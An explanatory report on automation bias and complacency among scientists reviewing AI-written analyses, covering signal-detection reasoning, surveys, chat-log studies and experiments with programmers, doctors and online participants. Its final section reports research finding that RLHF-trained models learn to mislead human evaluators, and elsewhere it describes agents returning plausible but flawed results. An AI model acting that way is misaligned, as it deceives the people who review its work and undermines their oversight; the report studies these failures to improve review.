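# Automation bias and complacency among scientists reviewing AI-generated analyses

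## What automation bias and complacency are, and what a review has to catch

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. Complacency is checking such a system less than its actual error rate and the consequences of its errors warrant. Psychologists studied both in the 1990s, mostly in pilots and in operators of industrial processes. Scientists now face the same problem, because AI systems run analyses that scientists used to run themselves, and scientists must decide whether to believe the results.

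### What lands on the reviewer's desk

The system is usually an AI agent, a language model that can open files, write and run code, read the output and choose its next step. Given a dataset and a question, it returns code, figures and a written conclusion. Any of these can be wrong without a visible sign. A program stops with an error message when the computer can't carry out an instruction, but code that performs the wrong analysis can run normally. A plotting routine will draw whatever numbers it receives, and the written conclusion may accurately describe a mistaken result.

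In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a laboratory tests whether a drug changes the level of a protein in cultured cells, using 24 samples, half of them treated. A technician processed all the treated samples on Monday with one reagent kit and all the untreated ones on Thursday with another. The drug has no effect, but Monday's kit gives readings 15 units too high. The AI agent compares the two groups, finds the treated samples 15 units higher, reports a small p-value and concludes that the drug raises the protein level.

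Statisticians would say that the treatment here is confounded with the laboratory batch (the set of samples processed together). Each measurement is a baseline, plus τ if the sample received the drug, plus β if it came from Monday's batch, plus noise. Every treated sample is also a Monday sample, so the data determine only the sum τ + β, which is 15. No analysis of these 24 samples can separate τ from β. If the agent includes both treatment and batch in its model, many statistical packages drop one and continue, perhaps with a note in the output. More samples in the same arrangement would narrow the error bars, but around τ + β rather than the drug's effect, τ.

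The figure and the code both look fine. To find the flaw, someone has to open the sample sheet and notice that the treatment and date columns match row for row. Differences between instruments cause similar problems outside the wet laboratory. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for reading eye scans that worked well on images from one machine but not on images from another, so its developers had to add a step to normalise the data.

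Good work elsewhere in the analysis, such as elegant code, is also weak evidence that the agent looked at the dates and handled the batches properly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that leading AI systems as of early 2026 did well at some difficult tasks but failed at simpler ones, and had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

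### Where the two concepts come from

Airlines automated the cockpit largely to reduce human error. Computers began to plan fuel-efficient routes, detect faults and do much of the flying, while the pilot's work shifted towards monitoring. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, argued that decision aids also create openings for new kinds of human error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An error of commission is acting on or approving a wrong output, whether or not the person checked it first.

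Both kinds of error can occur in the batch case. A reviewer who approves the claim that the drug raises the protein commits an error of commission. If the agent also supplies a list of data-quality warnings that doesn't mention the kits, and the reviewer assumes the list is complete, the reviewer commits an error of omission. A single approval can contain both errors. They are harder to separate in a review of an analysis than in cockpit experiments.

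Research on complacency developed separately and focused on operators who monitored an automated process but stopped watching it closely enough. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined this research with the work on automation bias and proposed that attention is central to both. They argue that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

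*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises some of the evidence on complacency. Operators handling several tasks at once were most complacent when an aid's reliability was high and constant, but reliability made no difference when monitoring was their only task. Eye-tracking studies found that operators who missed the automation's errors had looked at its display less. Moving the monitoring task to the centre of the screen did not fix the problem, however, so where operators look is evidently only part of the explanation.

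Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Few of the people studied were doing anything like reading a statistical analysis, so the effects can't be assumed to be the same size in scientists. The mechanism seems more likely to transfer, since a scientist reviewing an AI-run analysis usually also has experiments, students and deadlines to attend to.

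Researchers use the two terms inconsistently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tie automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. They study both at the first failure after a run of correct performance, when detection is especially poor (the first-failure effect). Challen and colleagues include giving predictions too much weight under "automation complacency", though most of the other authors would call it automation bias.

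Researchers disagree more substantially about whether complacency requires an error. Some infer it only when the operator has missed something. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, because it defines the supposed cause by its effect, and they point to the alternative of comparing how often a person checks with how often that person should. The alternative is better for a laboratory, because a reviewer who approves everything unread is complacent even in a year when the analyses happen to contain no errors. However, it requires a separate calculation of how much checking is rational.

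### Why overall accuracy is a poor measure

In a hypothetical laboratory, a reviewer checks 200 AI-run analyses a year, of which 20 are flawed. The reviewer catches 8 of the flawed analyses and wrongly flags 9 of the 180 sound ones. The hit rate, the share of flawed analyses that the reviewer catches, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The false alarm rate, the share of sound analyses that the reviewer wrongly flags, is 9 out of 180, or 5%.

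The reviewer correctly judges 8 flawed and 171 sound analyses, or 179 of 200 (89.5%). Approving every analysis without checking it would score 90%. The other 12 flawed analyses have gone out with the laboratory's approval.

Accuracy misleads here because sound analyses outnumber flawed ones nine to one, so it mostly reflects how reviewers handle sound work. It also hides whether a reviewer misses flaws because they cannot tell flawed work from sound or because they are reluctant to object. That reluctance is called the response criterion, meaning how much evidence of a flaw a reviewer needs before flagging one. In the textbook model of signal detection, the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each analysis is. The impressions from sound analyses form a bell curve, and those from flawed analyses form another of the same width with a higher average. The reviewer flags every analysis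 that falls above a cut-off. The distance between the curves represents the reviewer's ability to tell flawed work from sound, and the position of the cut-off is the criterion.

If a reviewer has a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the curves are about 1.4 standard deviations apart. If the same reviewer lowered the cut-off until the false alarm rate reached 20%, the hit rate would rise to about 71% with no gain in ability.

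| Reviewer | Flawed caught (of 20) | Sound wrongly flagged (of 180) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| As described | 8 | 9 | 89.5% |
| Same ability, lower criterion | 14 | 36 | 79% |
| Greater ability, same false alarm rate | 14 | 9 | 92.5% |

The reviewer with the lower criterion lets through half as many flawed analyses but has by far the worst accuracy in the table. The lower criterion prevents 6 misses and adds 27 false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss does more than four and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm means an afternoon of rechecking and a miss means a retraction, the lower criterion is clearly better. Doctors seem to reason this way already. According to Challen and colleagues, dermatologists err towards diagnosing cancer when a mole is ambiguous, which lowers their apparent accuracy but is critical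 for safety.

Skitka's first experiment shows the same problem with real data. Eighty undergraduates worked through a simplified flight simulation with 100 events that needed a response. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, while the others had only their instruments. The aid failed to announce 6 of the events and gave a wrong directive on another 6. Students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the instruments were always right.

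In Skitka's experiment, students with a decision aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for students without it. But on the 6 events that the aid failed to announce, aided students missed 2.44 on average and unaided students 0.18. Aided students also made an average of 3.92 errors of commission in the 6 cases where the aid gave a wrong directive. The participants were students earning course credit on a task that demanded quick responses, so the rates are weak evidence about scientists. The experiment does show that a decision aid can raise people's total score while making them much worse on the cases it gets wrong.

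### Three reasons for a miss

The laboratory can learn from the hit rate that 12 flawed analyses got through, but not why. Suppose the batch case is one of them. Perhaps the reviewer never received the sample sheet, or did not know that reagent kits differ, in which case even the most careful reading would not have caught the flaw. Perhaps the sheet was in the folder and the reviewer did not open it. Or the reviewer may have opened it, seen that every treated sample carried Monday's date, and approved the analysis, assuming the agent had dealt with it.

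A reviewer who didn't open the sheet was complacent, provided that the stakes and the error rate warranted a look. A reviewer who saw the dates and still deferred to the agent showed automation bias in the strict sense. A reviewer who lacked the sheet, or the knowledge to interpret it, was neither complacent nor biased. These cases are easy to confuse because, as Alberdi et al. (2009) observe, people often attribute misses with computer aids to complacency. A designer who accepts that explanation may assume that complacency is the main risk.

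*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides the most direct evidence on the reasons. The researchers trained 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students could call up the system's readings to verify each diagnosis. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown.

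Eleven students followed the aid's wrong advice. Six had not called up all the readings they needed. Four had called up all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen; three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low. One student knew the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain any of these cases, because the training was thorough and the readings clearly contradicted the aid.

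The four who looked without taking anything in belong with those who did not look, because the attention of both groups was elsewhere. An earlier experiment by the same researchers supports this. Students who caught the aid's error spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid, while students who viewed such readings but missed the error did not. A laboratory that relied on a log of opened files would count all four as having done their checks.

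On this evidence outright deference is rare, and Skitka's scenario studies tend to support this. She told 70 students that a flight computer and the cockpit gauges disagreed about which engine had failed, stated how reliable each source was, and asked which engine they would shut down. On average they followed whichever source was described as more reliable, with no preference for the computer or the gauges. Skitka inferred that people who follow bad automated advice have mostly failed to look at the other evidence, rather than looked and discounted it.

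Still, choices made on paper have no real consequences, and Manzey's breakdown covers only eleven students. Scientific evidence is also seldom as clear as a gauge that contradicts a diagnosis. A column of matching dates needs interpreting, which makes it easier for reviewers to fail to understand the evidence or to talk themselves into trusting the agent. The proportions among those students therefore can't be used to estimate the proportions in a laboratory.

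The remedy depends on why the reviewer missed the flaw. A reviewer who could not have found it needs the sample sheet, more time or a colleague who knows the assay, and being told to be vigilant will not help. A reviewer who did not look needs protected time and checks that require attention, such as writing down how many treated samples each batch contains. A reviewer who deferred to the AI may benefit from cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think for themselves before or while they see the AI's answer.

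Experiments with training suggest that one remedy may not reduce both errors of omission and errors of commission. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience an alarm system that missed faults and told the others only that failures might occur. Experiencing the misses reduced errors of omission but did not change errors of commission. Skitka, by contrast, found that explaining both kinds of error to students reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 but did not reduce errors of omission. An on-screen prompt to verify and a second crew member reduced neither. This partial improvement is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

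The laboratory should find out why its reviewer missed the 12 flawed analyses before it pays for a remedy. If the reviewer lacked the information needed to catch 6 of them, perfect attention and independence would raise the hit rate only from 40% to 70%, and the reviewer would still approve those 6.

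## How scientists check AI-written analyses now

Many laboratories have no formal review. The scientist who asks an AI tool for code usually also runs it, looks at the result and decides whether to keep it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, found this pattern in 527 accounts written by researchers in the summer of 2025. Each researcher described one recent task, how they had used an AI tool for it, and how they had decided that the output was acceptable. Almost all worked in the United States, mostly at universities. Students were the largest group, and the median respondent had programmed for six years.

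### What researchers report doing

The authors labelled the accounts to quantify them. One author read 106 accounts and drafted a list of checks. All three then independently labelled two batches of 25, refining the definitions after each batch. By the second batch, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first author labelled the rest alone. Twenty-one accounts were too vague to use, so the percentages refer to the other 506.

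| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output, such as tables or logs | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
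| Asked another person to check | 2.0% |

An account could mention several checks, but about half mentioned only one. The authors labelled only what people wrote, so they did not count someone who mentioned looking at a plot as also having run the code, although that person must have run it. They counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account mentioned a proper set of tests.

The low figures for tests and colleagues therefore don't measure how many scientists use them. In the same survey, 28.7% of these researchers reported regularly using unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code returns the right answer), and 33.6% reported regular code review. They may have tested the AI's code too without mentioning it, or they may save tests for code they expect to reuse. People may also exaggerate their diligence in surveys. Nobody checked whether the code in these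 accounts was correct, so the survey can't show how many errors went undetected.

An informal check is sometimes enough. Of the 100 accounts about making or changing plots, 56 mentioned looking at the plot, and one respondent called the result "literally visually validated". Looking at the plot is a reasonable check if the code only changed the colour of the bars, but much less reasonable if it also merged two datasets before plotting them, because a merge that drops a tenth of the patients can still produce a plot that looks normal.

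### Confidence is a poor guide to checking

The researchers also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the output. Confidence in evaluating the output was not reliably related to which checks they reported or to how many (a correlation of 0.05). It was modestly correlated with confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30). The short written accounts may be too crude to reveal a real link with checking. Still, a laboratory will learn little about what reviewers did by asking whether they are confident in an analysis. It would do better to ask which files they opened and what they compared.

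Less experienced programmers had more confidence in the tool than in themselves, and this reversed at about four years of experience. But programmers reported nearly the same checks regardless of experience.

The confidence questions came from a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people with more confidence in the AI scrutinised its output less, while those with more confidence in themselves scrutinised it more. This fits the idea that people rely on trust in place of some checking. But the survey relied on self-reports, and people may trust AI more on tasks where its output needs less checking.

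Experienced people may also misjudge how much a suggestion has influenced them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which estate agents valuing a property relied on a manipulated listing price as heavily as students did. The students tended to admit that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it.

### Errors that scientists missed in their own work

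Chat logs provide some evidence that doesn't depend on memory. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), O'Brien interviewed 14 scientists at the University of Michigan, ten of whom supplied logs of their conversations with AI tools. Most were confident they could screen the code for errors, and eleven said they ran it and inspected the output. But the logs contained three cases in which the checks had failed.

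One scientist asked ChatGPT to write a signal-processing program from the methods section of a paper. The program, about 40 lines long, smoothed the signal over twice the specified window. It also had a step labelled as merging events that were close together, which merged nothing. The scientist noticed neither problem until O'Brien asked about the code.

Another had inherited a script of more than 1,000 lines for an online experiment, with two versions of an attention check. She asked ChatGPT which to use, and it recommended one for its style and error handling. But the versions treated participants differently. One told them to turn up the volume and try again, while the other allowed up to two more attempts without mentioning the volume. Her choice, which appeared to be only about code, was therefore also a decision about experimental design.

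In the third case, a scientist gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of camera-control code and asked for a new feature. The revised code no longer turned the cameras on, and she found out the next day, when there were no data from the night.

These failures probably had different causes. The scientist with the inherited script couldn't read it when she started the job, so she may have been unable to spot the difference. The one with the camera had seen ChatGPT delete lines before and could have compared the old and new versions, so that failure looks more like complacency. All three cases involved ChatGPT and blocks of at least 40 lines. The length may have contributed, but O'Brien did not count the long blocks that people had checked successfully. The participants also chose which logs to share, so the three cases can't be used to estimate an error rate.

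Four of the 14 scientists used the AI's own explanations as a check. One accepted an unfamiliar function because the tool "gave a good paragraph about it". O'Brien calls this kind of check circular. The same model produced the code and the explanation, so a misinterpretation of the task in the code can be repeated in a fluent explanation. Many of these scientists used the tool because they found the official documentation hard to follow, so they were unlikely to check the explanation against that documentation.

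### Looking at the data only when something seems wrong

Interviews reveal little about the order in which people check things. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 people with data-analysis experience at a software company review analyses written by an AI assistant. The participants included software engineers and programme managers but no research scientists. They could see the assistant's explanation, its code, and the original, intermediate and final data. Eight of the ten analyses contained errors.

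In 41 of 52 reviews, participants began by reading the AI's explanation or code. When they noticed a possible problem and kept investigating, they looked more closely at the data next in 17 of 31 cases. After seeing that the AI had searched for the brand "Nivea" without considering "Nivea Men", one participant filtered the original table to see which products were missing.

Starting with the procedure can reveal errors. Two participants spotted steps in the wrong order just by reading the explanation. But it can also bias later checks. Gu and colleagues describe a participant who looked at the data but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The result matched, so he approved a wrong analysis.

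These conditions favoured finding errors, because the researchers had asked people to look for them and had shown them one in a tutorial. Even so, in 18 of the 52 reviews, the participant noticed no problem before reaching a verdict. Only 13 of the 52 reviews involved a correct analysis, so at least 5 of those 18 were reviews of flawed work.

Suppose that 8 of the 20 flawed analyses in the hypothetical laboratory produce something odd, such as a negative concentration, while the other 12 look normal. A reviewer who opens the data only when something looks odd will catch 8 at most, a hit rate of 40%. Investigating the odd results more thoroughly won't help with the other 12. To catch those, the reviewer has to open the data for every analysis, including the 180 sound ones. At ten minutes each, checking all 200 takes about 33 hours a year.

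AI agents probably make the problem worse. Three of the scientists O'Brien interviewed pasted error messages back into the chat until the code ran without errors. An agent can do this by itself before it returns anything. These repairs remove the most obvious errors, so a larger share of those that remain will look normal.

Most of the accounts from 2025 involved chatbots, but there is now some evidence about agents. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each used Claude Science, an agent from Anthropic, on their own data for about an hour. All ten inspected images to judge the work, and four opened data or results in a separate image viewer because the agent's static plots often didn't show what they needed. Eight had difficulty following what the agent was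 doing. Together, the scientists sent 100 messages and received 1,180 from the agent and 400 from a built-in AI reviewer.

Hugie and colleagues also ran a pilot with one scientist, a co-author of the paper. The scientist inspected the first cell outlines closely, then set that stage aside to get to the later analysis, which they said others would scrutinise more. Later measurements depend on those outlines. The pilot had only one participant, but many scientists will recognise the temptation to move on to the interesting part.

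### Four common checks on one analysis

The signal-processing error from O'Brien's logs is a good test of these habits. The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory wants to count bursts of electrical activity in a muscle. The published method makes all readings positive and smooths them with a 50-millisecond moving average. It counts a burst whenever the smoothed signal rises above half the normal burst height, then merges bursts less than 100 milliseconds apart. The agent smooths over 100 milliseconds instead, and its merging step does nothing.

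A moving average lowers any isolated burst that is shorter than its window. With the correct 50-millisecond window, a 40-millisecond burst keeps 80% of its height, and the program counts it. With the agent's 100-millisecond window, the burst keeps only 40%, and the program misses it. The agent's method also counts two longer bursts 80 milliseconds apart as two when they should count as one. If the correct total is 120, and the agent misses 15 short bursts and counts 14 such pairs as two bursts each, it reports 119.

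**Running the code** reveals missing files, invented functions and other faults that stop a program. Here the program finishes and prints 119. If the agent has already run it, a scientist who reruns it on the same machine learns little more than that this code and data produce that number.

**Looking at the plot** would reveal a flat line or bursts marked where the muscle was at rest, but nothing stands out among 119 marks across a long recording. Someone who zoomed in on the raw signal might see the short bursts, but the agent has plotted the smoothed signal, where they appear as low bumps.

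**Reading the code** could reveal both errors, with some effort. The code sets a window of 100 readings, so the reader needs to know the sampling rate and that the paper specifies 50 milliseconds. At 2,000 readings a second the window would be correct, but at 1,000 it is twice as long as it should be. A comment in the merging step describes what the step should do, so the reader has to trace the logic to see that the code does something else. The code alone also doesn't show where a reported number came from. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that 83% of the AI research systems it surveyed come with code, but only 38% come with random seeds and execution traces.

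**Asking for an explanation** may reveal the wrong smoothing window if the tool replies that it smooths over 100 milliseconds and the scientist remembers that the paper specified 50. If the scientist asks about the merging step, the tool may well paraphrase the comment.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that running the code, looking at its output and questioning the same AI all keep the scientist within one conversation with the tool, while a hand calculation, a reference result or a colleague brings in evidence that is at least partly independent. One respondent in the study made two small data files with obvious right answers and ran the code on those.

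The same method works on the muscle data if the scientist tests each artificial signal separately. A signal with a single 40-millisecond burst should give a count of 1, but the agent's program gives 0. A signal with two longer bursts 80 milliseconds apart should also give 1, but the program gives 2. If the scientist put both signals into the same test file, well apart from each other, the correct answer would be 2 and the faulty program would also return 2, so the test would miss both errors.

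No artificial signal would expose the flaw in the confounded drug experiment, because the code processes the numbers correctly and the flaw is visible only in the sample sheet.

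## How often reviewers accept wrong AI output in controlled tests

Experiments, unlike surveys and chat logs, can measure what share of errors reviewers miss, because the researchers know in advance which outputs are wrong. Most of the people tested have been programmers, doctors and paid online participants.

### Programmers judging AI-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition doesn't hold. Programmers use assertions to check that a function returns what it should. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can tell correct AI-written assertions from incorrect ones. Their 86 participants all knew Python, and about two-thirds were professional developers. Each saw a series of short functions with a description and an AI-written assertion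 about the result. They had to assume that the function worked and decide whether the assertion was correct. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject even one right result.

The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. They took 123 seconds on average to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

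The largest gap was for the function `common`, which takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion keeps each value in the first list that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the function's result. It then sorts these values and requires the result to match them. The clause about repeats is wrong because it counts them in the result, which never has any, instead of removing them from the first list, though the assertion seems to have a clause for every requirement.

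Suppose the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because the result contains exactly one 1, and drops the 2. That leaves [1, 1], which doesn't match [1], so the assertion rejects a correct result. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct one for the same function recognised that it was right.

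The function's description included two worked examples, but neither has a repeated value in its first list, so the faulty assertion passes both. Finding the flaw takes a new example with a repeated value in the right place, and people seldom looked for one until they were already suspicious. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. These programmers judged an assertion incorrect in 29 cases. In 18 of those cases, they had worked through an example that the assertion would get wrong, but in 14 of the 18 they did so to confirm a suspicion.

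Some assertions came with an AI-written comment describing them. Accurate comments did not improve the programmers' judgements compared with no comment. Programmers were less accurate with incomplete comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, than with accurate ones. Incomplete comments also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% with none, but the researchers treat this comparison as anecdotal. One incomplete comment for `common` included the requirements that values be in both lists and in order, but not that they be unique, so a reader who relied on it might never think about repeats.

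### Telling bias from difficulty

Kaufman and colleagues offer two explanations for the low hit rate. Programmers may tend to accept what an AI writes, or they may find it harder to spot a fault in a logical statement than to confirm a sound one.

The signal detection model from the start of this report partly explains why the programmers missed 51% of the flawed assertions. Their hit rate of 49% and false alarm rate of 26% put the curves for sound and flawed assertions only about 0.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.4 for the hypothetical laboratory's reviewer. With a cut-off midway between the curves, they would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly. Reluctance to object therefore accounts for about 13 of the 51 percentage points, and poor ability to tell the assertions apart accounts for the other 38. These estimates are rough because they pool 86 people and 52 different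 assertions.

The programmers' reluctance to reject assertions did not extend to every function. For one called `match_parens`, they caught the incorrect assertion 82% of the time but recognised the correct one only 18% of the time. Each assertion drew only about 14 responses, so these figures are imprecise, but a general readiness to accept AI output can't explain them.

People who are reluctant to object to an AI's analysis may be just as reluctant to reject a colleague's, so the AI may not be the reason. Testing whether it is requires more groups. Suppose researchers use the confounded drug experiment, in which every treated sample came from Monday's batch. They give one group of scientists only the data and the sample sheet to analyze. A second group reviews the finished analysis believing a colleague did it, and a third reviews the same analysis knowing an AI agent did it. The table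 uses invented numbers to show what share of each group would notice the batch problem under three explanations.

| Group | The flaw is hard to find | People trust any finished analysis too much | People trust AI in particular too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the analysis unaided | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Reviews it as a colleague's work | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Reviews it as an AI's work | 40% | 40% | 40% |

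A study that includes only people reviewing AI work gets 40% whether they trust AI in particular too much or trust any finished analysis too much. The second case is still automation bias as defined here, because it includes trusting an AI's analysis too much. But to reduce it, a laboratory would have to get reviewers to work from the data before they saw anyone's answer. Reminding them that the work came from an AI would help only if they trusted AI in particular.

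### Online participants checking extracted figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

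The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. People caught 82% of errors such as confused digits. They caught about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, which they could find by checking the table carefully. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule about which emissions to count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The difficulty of the task seems to explain this better than deference to the AI does, and another result supports that. In one table the AI's figure was right, but people needed to understand two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see why. Only 21% accepted the figure, whereas participants who simply deferred to the AI would have accepted it.

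A single hit rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's reviewers catch 80% of slips and 31% of conceptual errors. If 15 of the 20 flawed analyses contain slips and 5 contain conceptual errors, the reviewers will catch about 14. If 5 contain slips and 15 contain conceptual errors, they will catch about 9. AI agents that rerun their code until it works probably bring laboratories closer to the second case.

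Beck and colleagues also varied three features of the task. The AI's first three figures were all correct for some people and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. That finding does not extend to longer runs of correct output. A bonus payment also made no meaningful difference.

Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while others could just mark it as wrong. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The extra work had made them less willing to reject figures, which is a change in their response criterion. Many review forms probably discourage rejection unintentionally by asking for a written explanation of every rejection but only a tick for approval.

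Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. But more than half the figures in this test were wrong, which favoured people who objected often. In a laboratory where one analysis in ten is flawed, equally sceptical reviewers would raise many more false alarms for each flaw they caught. The finding is also only a correlation, and fewer than half the participants had completed the attitude survey.

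Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had no group that read the tables without seeing a figure from the AI, so nobody knows whether people would have applied the counting rules any better on their own.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Experts also do worse when AI advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

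Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set, which had wrong advice in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. The first group gave the right diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. The 76.1% presumably covers all six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with unaltered advice, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice.

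The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, but no group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether wrong advice lowered one group's score or correct advice raised the other's. The wrong advice did no harm if doctors working alone would also have got 62% of those cases right, but it caused most of the difference if they would have got 85% right.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial by the same group. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors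 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so at least some of the errors were avoidable. But this trial has a similar gap to the earlier one. The rating gave doctors new information about which recommendations to doubt, so the gain doesn't show whether the doctors without it had failed to check the recommendations or had lacked the knowledge to spot the errors.

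### Experiments with an unaided group

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, some of whom worked without AI. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and picked details that their language model almost always got wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know".

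In the experiment that also measured confidence, people were right 28% of the time without AI but only 10% of the time when they could consult it. With access to AI, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 17% to 1%, and average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Difficulty alone can't explain the drop in accuracy, because people working without AI faced the same questions. The AI's answers replaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given, and some sensible admissions of ignorance.

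However, participants couldn't have known how bad the model was at these questions, and it isn't unreasonable to trust a tool that has usually been right about other things. Skitka's flight simulation is a stricter test of bias in this respect, because her students knew the instruments were more reliable than the aid.

Studies of AI-assisted programming have also included groups working without AI, with mixed results. The best known is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), in which Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked 47 people, mostly students, to write short programs in which mistakes could create security risks. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 to work without it.

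In one task, participants wrote code to add a student's name and age to a database. Of those with the AI assistant, 36% wrote code that would let a malicious user insert commands through the name field, compared with 7% of those without it. People with the assistant also did worse on three of the other four tasks, but on every task they rated their own code as more secure than the unaided group rated theirs. On the encryption task, people who wrote insecure code rated its security at 3.5 on average if they had the assistant and 2.0 if they did not.

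The evidence that people wrote less secure code with the assistant is weaker than the paper's fame suggests, because the unaided group had only 14 people. Combining all the tasks and adjusting for experience and security training gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants were also writing code rather than only reviewing it, so the results reflect both the quality of the assistant's suggestions and how well people checked them.

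Later work has not shown that AI assistants generally make code less secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers wrote one security-related program with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot made the code more likely to work but not significantly more secure. The paper also reviews earlier experiments. In one with 58 students, AI raised the number of critical security bugs by at most 10%. In another with 25 students and professionals, code written with Copilot was more secure only on complex problems.

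Later research has better supported the finding of false confidence. Mousavi and colleagues told developers that they would assess the code for security, but many developers still failed to recognise that their code was insecure. Only two mentioned security in their instructions to Copilot.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Reviewers can also become less accurate without any change in how they work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

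After the model's training, people's error rate in judging its answers to questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. With a more general reward in training, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. On programming tasks, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. People approved more answers after training, including more wrong ones, though the answers were not necessarily more correct.

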